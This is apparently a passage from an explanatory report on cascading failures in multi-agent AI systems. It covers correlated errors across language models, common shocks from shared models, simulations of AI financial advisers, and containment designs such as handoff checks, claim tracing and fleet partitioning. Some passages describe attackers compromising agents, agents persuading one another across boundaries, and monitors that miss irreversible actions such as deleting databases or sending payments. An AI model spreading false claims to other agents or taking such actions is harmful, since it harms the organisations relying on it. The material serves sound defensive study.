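These exponents would be hard to observe among agents because they require several stages to be at the threshold at once, and cascades much larger than most companies' systems. Weak feedback also changes them. For example, if each failure causes 0.5 failures in the next department and 0.01 in the previous one, with the whole system still at the threshold, the exponent returns to 3/2 for cascades of more than roughly 200 failures. The growth in average cascade size is more relevant in practice, since it doesn't require any stage to be at its threshold.

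### Calculating the whole distribution

*Cascade Size Distributions* (Burkholz and Quackenbush, 2021) gives a method, called message passing, for calculating the exact probability of every possible cascade size when the links are known and form a tree. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Each node sends its parent two distributions of the number of failures in its own branch, one for the case where the parent fails and one for the case where it doesn't. The parent combines the distributions from its branches and sends the result upward.

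The average number of failures doesn't show how widely outcomes can vary. Suppose a delegation tree has 13 agents: a root, three managers and three workers under each manager. The root has failed, and a failed agent passes the fault to each agent directly below it with probability q = 0.5. Each manager's branch then has zero, one, two, three or four failures with probabilities 8/16, 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Across all three branches, the average is 4.75 failures including the root, but the root is the only failure 12.5% of the time, and at least seven of the 13 agents fail 24% of the time.

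Considering the distribution of outbreak sizes, and not only the average, can also change which agent is worth protecting. Burkholz and Quackenbush give an example in which a group of three people is connected to a group of five, and ask which of the two connecting people to vaccinate. Vaccinating the one in the larger group gives the smallest average outbreak, but vaccinating the one in the smaller group, where contacts are closer, gives the lowest chance that at least three quarters of the people become infected.

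For networks with loops, the method removes links until a tree remains, then raises each node's initial chance of failure to compensate. This worked well on a sparse network of 4,475 companies and, unexpectedly, on a dense biological network of 201 nodes. On a YouTube network with 1.1 million users, it overestimated the average cascade size and needed a correction based on 100 simulated cascades. Where there are many short loops, the method underestimates how much cascade sizes vary, because closely connected nodes tend to fail together.

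### Simulating cascades and measuring workflows

Simulation can handle loops, hubs, retries and changing links if someone can write down the rules, but it estimates rare events poorly. With 10,000 simulated cascades, a 1% chance can be estimated to within about 0.2 percentage points, but a one-in-10,000 event will typically occur once or not at all. On a tree with 181 nodes, Burkholz and Quackenbush needed about 555,000 simulations to match the accuracy of message passing, which took less than a thousandth of a second.

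A simulation also can't be more accurate than its transmission probabilities. For a small team with a fixed workflow, measuring how the agents respond to planted errors is better, as Yu and colleagues do. They treat every call to an agent as a separate node, so three rounds of feedback become three copies of the same agents in a row. The resulting graph has no loops, so the number of paths to add up is finite.

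Every finished run, once unfolded into a one-way workflow, has a largest eigenvalue of zero, even if the error reached every agent. The sum over paths still measures how strongly the error affected the result.

Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 paired runs per agent for their measurements, which reduced the uncertainty of their estimates to roughly a fifth of what it was with five runs. Their results showed that the method ranks workflows better than it predicts the size of the damage.

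### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how many agents there are, how much is known about their links, and whether errors can return to an agent that has already passed them on.

| System | Method |
|---|---|
| A team of up to a few dozen agents with a fixed workflow | Plant errors in the real system and add up the measured effects along all paths |
| A delegation tree of any size, with known transmission probabilities and faults that don't return as new briefs | Message passing, with a separate calculation for a failure at the root |
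| Dozens to thousands of agents with hubs, retries or links that change during the task | Simulation, using measured transmission probabilities |
| Thousands of agents with few links each, where only the numbers of links are known | The branching number R, if the network passes the distance test of Melnik and colleagues |
| A long-running system in which outputs become inputs again | The eigenvalue test for whether an error can keep circulating, then simulation for how far it spreads |

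## What changes when the agents share a model or a supplier?

A branching process counts failures that pass from one agent to another. Agents that run on the same model can also fail together without any contact, because each makes the same mistake on the same kind of input. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues calls this kind of common shock "monoculture collapse" and lists it separately from cascading failures.

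When agents share a model, a tool or a data source, they are less diversified than the same number of independent agents. If three agents each err 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time. Suppose instead that all three rely on one data source that is wrong 1% of the time, and that each also makes independent errors in about another 1% of cases. Each agent is still wrong 2% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 1.03% of the time, almost nine times as often. Adding more agents can't bring that figure below 1%.

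A company that knows about a shared data source can model it as one more supplier, linked to every agent that uses it. If the source fails, it starts an ordinary cascade. This approach works less well for a flaw in a shared model because nothing passes along a link when the agents fail. Every copy of the model has had the flaw since training, and the flaw does no harm until an input triggers it.

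If a company assumes that each failure caused the ones soon after it, it will mistake a common shock for a cascade and overestimate R. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a company can't use total losses to distinguish a hidden common cause from contagion or imitation, since all three make agents fail together. One way to tell them apart is to limit which agents can communicate, which should make failures that spread between agents rarer without affecting those that have a common cause.

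### A tail loss that more agents don't reduce

Nagaraj and Lee write the loss that agent k causes in a given period as

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ.

The common shock J equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The factor aₖ is the agent's exposure to the shock, and ξₖ is the agent's own loss, which has mean μ and is independent of the other agents' losses.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst periods, for example the worst 5%. At level τ, it averages over the worst share 1 − τ of periods, so the worst 5% corresponds to τ = 0.95. If exposures average 1 and p is at most 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the loss per agent approaches

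Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

as the number of agents grows. The agents' own losses average out to μ, but the shock doesn't average out because it hits all of them in the same period.

For example, if a shock of size 100 has a 1% probability in each period and there are no other losses, the average loss per agent is 1. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of periods, is 20, because the loss is 100 in one-fifth of those periods and zero in the rest. The table compares this case with one in which each agent has an independent 1% chance of losing 100.

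| Number of agents | Worst-5% average per agent, independent failures | Worst-5% average per agent, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 20 |

The average loss is 1 in every case, so a company that looked only at averages would see no difference between the columns.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative. In one simulation with 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall was 0.752, close to the formula's 0.750. That confirms the algebra, but the size and probability of a real common shock are still unknown.

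Expected shortfall can also fail to reflect the benefit of using several models. Suppose half the agents use one model and half use another, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a shock. A shock now causes an average loss of 50 per agent instead of 100, but shocks are about twice as frequent. The worst 5% of periods still include every shock, so the expected shortfall over those periods stays at 20. Over the worst 1% of periods, it drops from 100 to about 50.

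### When agents imitate one another

Nagaraj and Lee next let agents respond to each other. Each agent adds to its own loss a fraction λ of the average loss among the others, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. The average loss per agent then becomes

(average of aₖJ + average of ξₖ) / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, every loss in the example doubles, so the average rises from 1 to 2 and the expected shortfall from 20 to 40. The multiplier has the same form as the average cascade size, 1/(1 − R), because agents also imitate the imitators.

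Imitation at a constant rate amplifies a common shock but does not create one. Without a common shock, imitation raises a large group's losses to about the same level in every period.

Agents that share no model, prompt or tool can still have high losses at the same time if they defer to one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of such agents, each agent's own losses average 0.15. The imitation rate λ is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful, so the loss per agent is 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in normal periods and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 in stressful ones. The overall average is 0.173, but the expected shortfall is 0.292 even with an unlimited number of agents. Rising deference acts as a common factor because all the agents come under stress at the same time, and giving each one a different model wouldn't remove it.

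Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so λ may normally be low. But the models began to follow the crowd when they were told to maximise profit and following the crowd was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change λ.

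### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Using several models protects against a common shock only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

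Later studies in other fields found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

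Models may behave more alike as they become more capable. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. But all 21 pairs compared came from the same seven models, so this is fairly weak evidence for a general trend.

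Different models vote more independently than copies of the same model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as reviewing code and checking facts. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, while open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These correlations are between assumed underlying scores that determine the votes, and the correlation between the errors themselves is usually lower.

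Model family is a poor guide to how independent two different models are. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

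### What correlated errors do to a majority vote

A common way to express the loss of diversity is the effective number of voters. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth only about ten. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three trading signals generated by language models had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them worth 1.03 voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent signals of the same quality.

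In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent judges. It was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. The same problem appeared in the Colombian law study, where a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

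Adding voters reduces errors only up to a point. Li and Hai show that if all voters have accuracy a, above one half, and their underlying scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ = 0.6, agents that each err 2% of the time produce a wrong majority 0.4% of the time, however many of them vote. That is five times better than one agent but still worse than three independent ones. If each agent errs 20% of the time, an unlimited number of voters lowers the error rate only to about 14%.

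A check by a second model has a similar limit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agents each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors were independent, and 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce the 9.8% to 8.2%, but halving both error rates with ρ still at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%.

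Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, so choosing a checker from another family did not consistently help. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

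Agreement among models is much better evidence of a correct answer in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families and found that they were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions. On one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. They had made the same assumption about units, so their agreement was not evidence that the assumption was right.

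Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds that on open-ended questions, these joint failures happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never happened. A company that wants to estimate the probability of a common shock therefore has to count joint failures directly.

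### Similar agents pass on more errors

Sharing a model also makes cascades more likely, because the agent that receives an error tends to have the same blind spots as the agent that made it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without labels showing which model had written them. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

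These odds give a rough estimate of the effect on the transmission probability q. Suppose an agent accepts 30% of the errors it receives from a different model, which is odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 to 8.5 gives a q between 0.50 and 0.78 for errors from a copy of itself. If each agent has three dependants, R rises from 0.9 to between 1.5 and 2.4, which moves the system from below the threshold to well above it. The experiment measured only whether a model accepted an answer, so the effect in real handoffs could be larger or smaller.

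Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the same pattern across many more tasks. They had models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept producing solutions until the checker accepted one. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

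This may not contradict the finding that family names are a poor guide to shared errors, because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues' checkers read another model's full solution, which may persuade a model that reasons similarly. In the studies by Gorbett and colleagues and by Li and Hai, each model judged the same material independently. A checker from another family may therefore be more useful for reviewing finished work than for adding a vote.

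Two agents with the same model can still have different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can find errors in an identical model's work if it sees several competing answers, concentrates on one claim or looks up the original source, rather than only rereading the same text.

A common shock can also start a cascade by making many agents fail at once. Consider 10,000 agents that have eight suppliers each on average and act on a claim only when two suppliers agree. If 0.1% of agents fail independently in each period, the ten or so failures stay contained. Now suppose the average failure rate is the same, but the failures come from a shared flaw that disables a random 10% of agents in 1% of periods. Each time this happens, the initial failures far exceed the 0.9% needed to start a large cascade, and nearly every agent fails.

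### Crowding and sell-offs among AI financial advisers

Similar behaviour is useful when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language-model agents traded alongside random traders. As the share of agents grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Because the agents responded alike to this shared information, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline when only agents were trading.

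*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, October 2026) reports a larger simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. The simulation uses 20 large American stocks, with returns based on real data from 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent forms a view of the stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The simulated model providers have the same market shares as consumer chatbots had in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5% of usage.

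With these shares, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. Using a very large number of equally popular models would raise the figure only to 3.5, because the models partly agree. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's personal situation. At 80%, the formula would give about 6 investors instead of 2.

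Concentration matters most when one provider fails. Kohli made the agents of a single provider too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider was dominant, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider had the same error, prices fell by about 1.2–1.3% whether or not the market was concentrated.

Similar views also cause crowding, in which many agents buy or sell the same stocks. Replacing the concentrated market with ten equal providers reduced the resulting distortions in relative prices by only 1–5%, while making advice more personal reduced them by 10–15%. Similarities among the models therefore seem to matter more than the number of companies supplying them.

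In the simulation, market-wide sell-offs happened because many agents follow automatic rules that cut holdings when prices become volatile or losses reach a limit. The whole market falls only when agents reduce their total holdings together. Shared views don't usually cause this, because an agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, which moves money around within the market.

Kohli measured these sell-offs by the market fall that agents caused over five days, using the size of fall exceeded in only 1% of cases. This fall was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Switching to ten equal providers barely changed it, but giving agents different selling thresholds cut it by about half, even though they still used the same models.

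The agents don't communicate, but selling by some lowers prices and can trigger selling by others. If each fall in prices causes a further fall κ times as large, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original. Even in a deliberately harsh version of the simulation, the estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which would add about 6% to the original fall. Most of the selling therefore seems to come from agents reacting at once to the same market conditions (a common shock) rather than from one sale triggering the next.

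The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity of their views using measurements of real models, including some by Ross and colleagues. There is not yet enough real trading by AI advisers to test the results. Real agents might also override a selling rule, or behave alike for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as looking up the same sources.

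## Which design choices limit cascades, and what do they cost?

A flaw in a shared model can make many agents fail at once, even if they have few links. Failures that spread from one agent to the next are easier to control. An organisation can make its agents less likely to accept a fault, reduce how many agents depend on each one, divide the agents into separate blocks, or trace a false claim and withdraw it.

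All of these except the blocks lower the branching number R. In the model of Niu and colleagues, if all agents are alike, R is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim it receives, multiplied by the number of times a sender passes the claim on before correcting it. Suppose agents adopt 30% of the false claims they receive, and each sender reaches four others an hour for two hours before correcting the claim. Then R = 0.3 × 4 × 2 = 2.4. Halving the adoption rate with better checks lowers R to 1.2, which still allows large cascades. Halving the time to correction as well lowers R to 0.6.

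### Checking at handoffs

A human colleague who received a forecast ten times too high would probably question it. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues note that an AI agent typically accepts such an input as valid, so someone has to build the check into the workflow.

Giving evidence to one well-chosen agent may bring much of the benefit of giving it to every agent, at a lower cost. Yu and colleagues used REPA, their method for predicting how errors spread, to find the agent whose work had deteriorated most beyond what its inputs explained, and gave that agent alone retrieved passages relevant to the original question. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points across three models, for 16% more tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for). Giving the passages to every agent used about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens. It was clearly more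 accurate on the oldest of the three models, but only two points better on the second and four points worse on the largest.

This is a reliability measure. The researchers planted no errors in that test, so the gain probably came mostly from supplying missing facts, and it doesn't show that q fell. Another of their tests is closer to a test of fault containment. They disabled selected agents' functions, which cut a team's accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring the original instructions of one agent, chosen by REPA, raised accuracy to 31%.

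Using different models can also lower q, because an attack written for one model may fail against another. Running several copies of an agent and taking a vote is less clearly worthwhile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) replaced the single agent that extracted hazards with three that voted, which tripled the work at that step. The vote protected against having picked the weakest of the three but was not clearly better than using the best one alone.

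Labels on messages can also affect whether agents accept them. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues with six copies of grok-4.3, every false report carried a reliability rating of 0.80, and each agent had its own source rated between 0.74 and 0.90. In all 420 decisions, the agents accepted the report only if it was rated higher than their own source. The adoption rate of one third therefore resulted from the ratings the researchers chose, and is weak evidence of how readily models accept ordinary errors. The experiment does suggest that accurate ratings could lower q and inflated ones could raise it.

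### Limiting dependants

In Burkholz and colleagues' model, damage diversification usually makes cascades among banks smaller, because a failing bank's neighbours split a fixed amount of damage. Agents that receive copies of a wrong forecast each get the whole error.

Niu and colleagues show that R grows in proportion to the number of dependants if every link carries the same exposure, but stays the same if each sender divides a fixed communication budget among its dependants. Even then, in their simulations of 32 agents at R = 1.2, between 16% and 28% of runs became outbreaks, depending on the density of the network.

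A fixed budget is realistic if an agent needs to hear a claim several times before adopting it, or if each message goes to only some of the dependants. It doesn't help when one copy of a wrong number is enough to mislead an agent. In that case, damage diversification requires a limit on either the number of dependants or what each may do with the output.

Suppose twenty purchasing agents use the same forecast, and each may spend up to $50,000 without approval. A wrong forecast can then cost at most $1 million before a person sees an order. If the company doubles the number of agents and halves each one's limit, the maximum stays the same. This is damage diversification in money but not in cascade size, because all forty agents still act on the wrong forecast. The drawback is that more legitimate orders have to wait for approval.

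Limiting the number of dependants works best where a few agents have many suppliers as well as many dependants. In the earlier example, one agent in ten had 22 suppliers and 22 dependants, the others had two of each, and R was 3.9. Giving every agent four of each keeps the number of links the same but lowers R to 1.2.

Replacing a busy agent with several copies doesn't reduce the average number of dependants that fail if the copies all use the same supplier. Suppose an orchestrator has 100 dependants, and a fault passes from an agent to each of its dependants with probability q = 0.3. A fault in the orchestrator's supplier then brings down 0.3 × 100 × 0.3 = 9 of the 100 on average. If ten copies serve ten dependants each, three copies fail on average and each brings down three dependants, which again makes nine. Limiting the orchestrator's dependants has only moved the problem to the supplier,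 which now has ten dependants instead of one. The copies do make large losses rarer. With a single orchestrator, a supplier fault has a 30% chance of bringing down about 30 dependants at once. With ten copies, a loss that large is very rare if the copies fail independently, but that is unlikely if they run on the same model.

### Dividing the fleet into blocks

Nagaraj and Lee prove that splitting a large fleet of agents into m equal blocks, with no links between them, limits a cascade that starts from a single agent to a share S/m of the fleet, where S is the share a large cascade would bring down if the fleet were undivided. The cascade can't leave the block where it began, and it brings down the same share S of that block.

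At R = 1.5, a large cascade reaches 58% of an undivided fleet, so dividing the fleet into ten blocks reduces that to about 6%. In a simulation of 4,000 agents at R = 2, the largest outbreak fell from 80% of an undivided fleet to 5% of one with 16 blocks. Dividing the fleet doesn't make large cascades any less likely, though, and at R = 1.5, 58% of seeds still start one.

The calculation assumes that agents keep the same average number of links and find all their partners inside their own block. If the links were originally random, nine in ten would cross a boundary between the ten blocks. Cutting those links without replacing them would reduce R to 0.15, but agents would lose 90% of their partners. Blocks are therefore least disruptive where the work is already divided, for example between clients or departments that share little.

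Nagaraj and Lee stress that the limit applies only to a single seed. An attacker who compromises agents in several blocks can start a cascade in each. At R = 1.5, one seed in each of ten blocks brings down 34% of the fleet on average, since about four in ten seeds fail to start a large cascade. With five seeds in each block, the loss is back to almost 58%. A flaw in a shared model can have the same effect without an attacker. Giving a new model to a few agents first helps protect against this, because a flaw then can't affect every agent on the same day.

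Persuasion also limits how well separate blocks can contain a cascade. A company might give each block its own passwords and tools but still let all its agents message one another. If persuasion alone has a branching number above 1, a large cascade reaches at least as many agents as it would through persuasion alone, however many blocks there are. With a branching number of 1.2, that minimum is 31% of the fleet.

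Weaker persuasion can also make the blocks ineffective. In the earlier example, technical links and persuasion each contributed 0.6 to an R of 1.2. If a persuaded agent spreads the failure by both routes, persuasion carries it from block to block, and a large cascade still reaches 31% of the fleet, the same as with no blocks. The failure dies out only if persuaded agents can spread it through persuasion but not through technical links.

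To block this route, Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to tell their principal's instructions from text that another agent passed on. A request from another agent also shouldn't carry the principal's permissions. The bluntest measure is to let agents message only the agents they need to, but this also prevents useful contacts that nobody planned.

### Tracing and retracting claims

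*From Spark to Fire* tests a program that sits between agents and keeps a record of every claim they make. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. Claims that it can neither confirm nor reject go through one of three procedures:

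- In "speed" mode, it forwards them with a label saying that they are uncertain.
- In "balanced" mode, it first verifies those that come from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or decide.
- In "strict" mode, it verifies all of them.

The researchers planted false claims in three of the six frameworks and compared these modes with other defences. The averages include both plain and persuasive versions of the claims:

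| Defence | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Claim tracing, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

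For comparison, an unprotected run took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. Strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens as speed mode and raises the share of usable products by five percentage points, so it makes sense only where an error would be very harmful. The filter on whole messages kept the error out of most products, but largely by stopping teams from finishing, so counting errors isn't enough to judge a safeguard.

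Some results in LangGraph were weaker than the averages. Speed mode kept the false claim out of only 58% of products when the claim looked like company policy, and all three modes kept it out of 77% when it looked like an urgent security fix.

Most of the protection comes from stopping messages rather than detecting errors. When the researchers left detection on but turned off blocking and returning, only 3.1% of products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Detection alone still used 35,000 tokens per run.

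Like REPA-guided retrieval, this is a reliability measure tested on small teams, not on a large network. The program could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so a company without an authoritative record of, say, which database is current would probably see lower success rates.

Claim tracing mostly catches errors before the next agent reads the message, so it lowers transmission at least as much as it speeds up recovery. When an error gets through, the record of claims shows where it entered and which agents repeated it. Investigators can also reconstruct such a record from old logs. But retracting a claim doesn't undo an order that an agent has already placed.

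### Fewer links also mean less correction

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in teams of six agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that a team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had got wrong.

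Connecting agents in a chain reduced the influence of the wrong answer by up to 19% compared with a fully connected team, but full connection increased the influence of the right answer by 10.5% compared with a chain. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links. The influence score divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, so it probably understates how much the number of links affects the influence of both wrong and right answers.

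Niu and colleagues calculate when a network can have enough links to correct errors but few enough to contain them. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time. If an agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Containment requires keeping R below 1. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, R reaches 1 at 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If they adopt two thirds, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so no network meets both.

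The estimate of how many links agents need for correction holds only if they make mistakes independently. Agents that are right 65% of the time can't reach 90% accuracy with any number of neighbours if the correlation between their underlying scores is even 0.1, according to Li and Hai's formula for correlated voters. Adding links between such agents would increase risk without getting them to 90%.

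The conflict is less severe, however, if agents compare messages before acting. The calculation assumes that an agent takes a vote of 17 answers to find the truth, but may adopt a false claim from a single message. An agent that always waited for the vote would rarely adopt a false claim from one message, and could safely have many neighbours. The drawback would then be the delay and the tokens spent reading the other 16 answers, instead of a higher risk of cascades.

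### Actions that nobody can undo

Correction can't help once an agent has deleted the only copy of a database or sent an irrevocable payment. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works in such cases, and they support this with a calculation. Suppose each irreversible action costs at least θ and one happens in a share p of work sessions, where p is below 1%. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least θp/0.01, however much the organisation spends on reviewing its agents or making other actions reversible. In their illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.6%, so this loss is at least $30,000, twelve times what the organisation is willing to bear. The cheapest acceptable design in that illustration makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible.

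The proof assumes that review never stops an irreversible action in time. That is true of an audit the next morning, but a manager who has to approve a payment before it is sent can stop it. Nagaraj and Lee count compulsory approval as prevention because the agent can't complete the action alone. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of prevention, and the practical question is whether a check happens before or after the action. The results for claim tracing without blocking support Nagaraj and Lee here, since detection alone achieved almost nothing.

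Automatic monitors that hold an action until they have checked it can prevent harm only as reliably as they recognise it. The strict mode of claim tracing still let the error into 6% of final products. A monitor that missed 6% of irreversible actions would fall short of the 99% in the illustration, although the two figures measure different things and the 99% depends on invented costs.

Prevention also blocks useful actions. An agent that can't delete databases can't delete obsolete ones, so a person has to do it. A less disruptive option is to give the dangerous permission to fewer agents. In the model, halving the share of agents exposed to a common shock reduces the extra loss from that shock by as much as blocking half of the irreversible actions it would cause.

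### Who can apply these measures

An organisation can apply most of these measures only to agents it controls. The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents deal with one another over public infrastructure that has no central authority. The framework's main message is that controls move further out of the organisation's reach with each step. Applied to cascades, it suggests the following:

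| Measure | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at handoffs | At every handoff | On its own agents, and on others if the rules require it | On its own agents only |
| Limits on dependants | Set directly | Set by the platform | Hard to enforce, since anyone may copy an output |
| Separate blocks | Set directly | Set by the platform | Only by restricting its own agents' contacts |
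| Tracing and retracting claims | One complete record | Needs a record that all members share | It can publish a correction but can't make others use it |

No single organisation can calculate R in an open environment, because it doesn't know how many agents use its outputs or how carefully they check them. Reid and colleagues recommend identifying the setting before deciding whether to deploy an agent, since controls that suffice inside one company may not suffice outside it. In all three settings, an organisation can limit what its own agents may spend, delete or publish.
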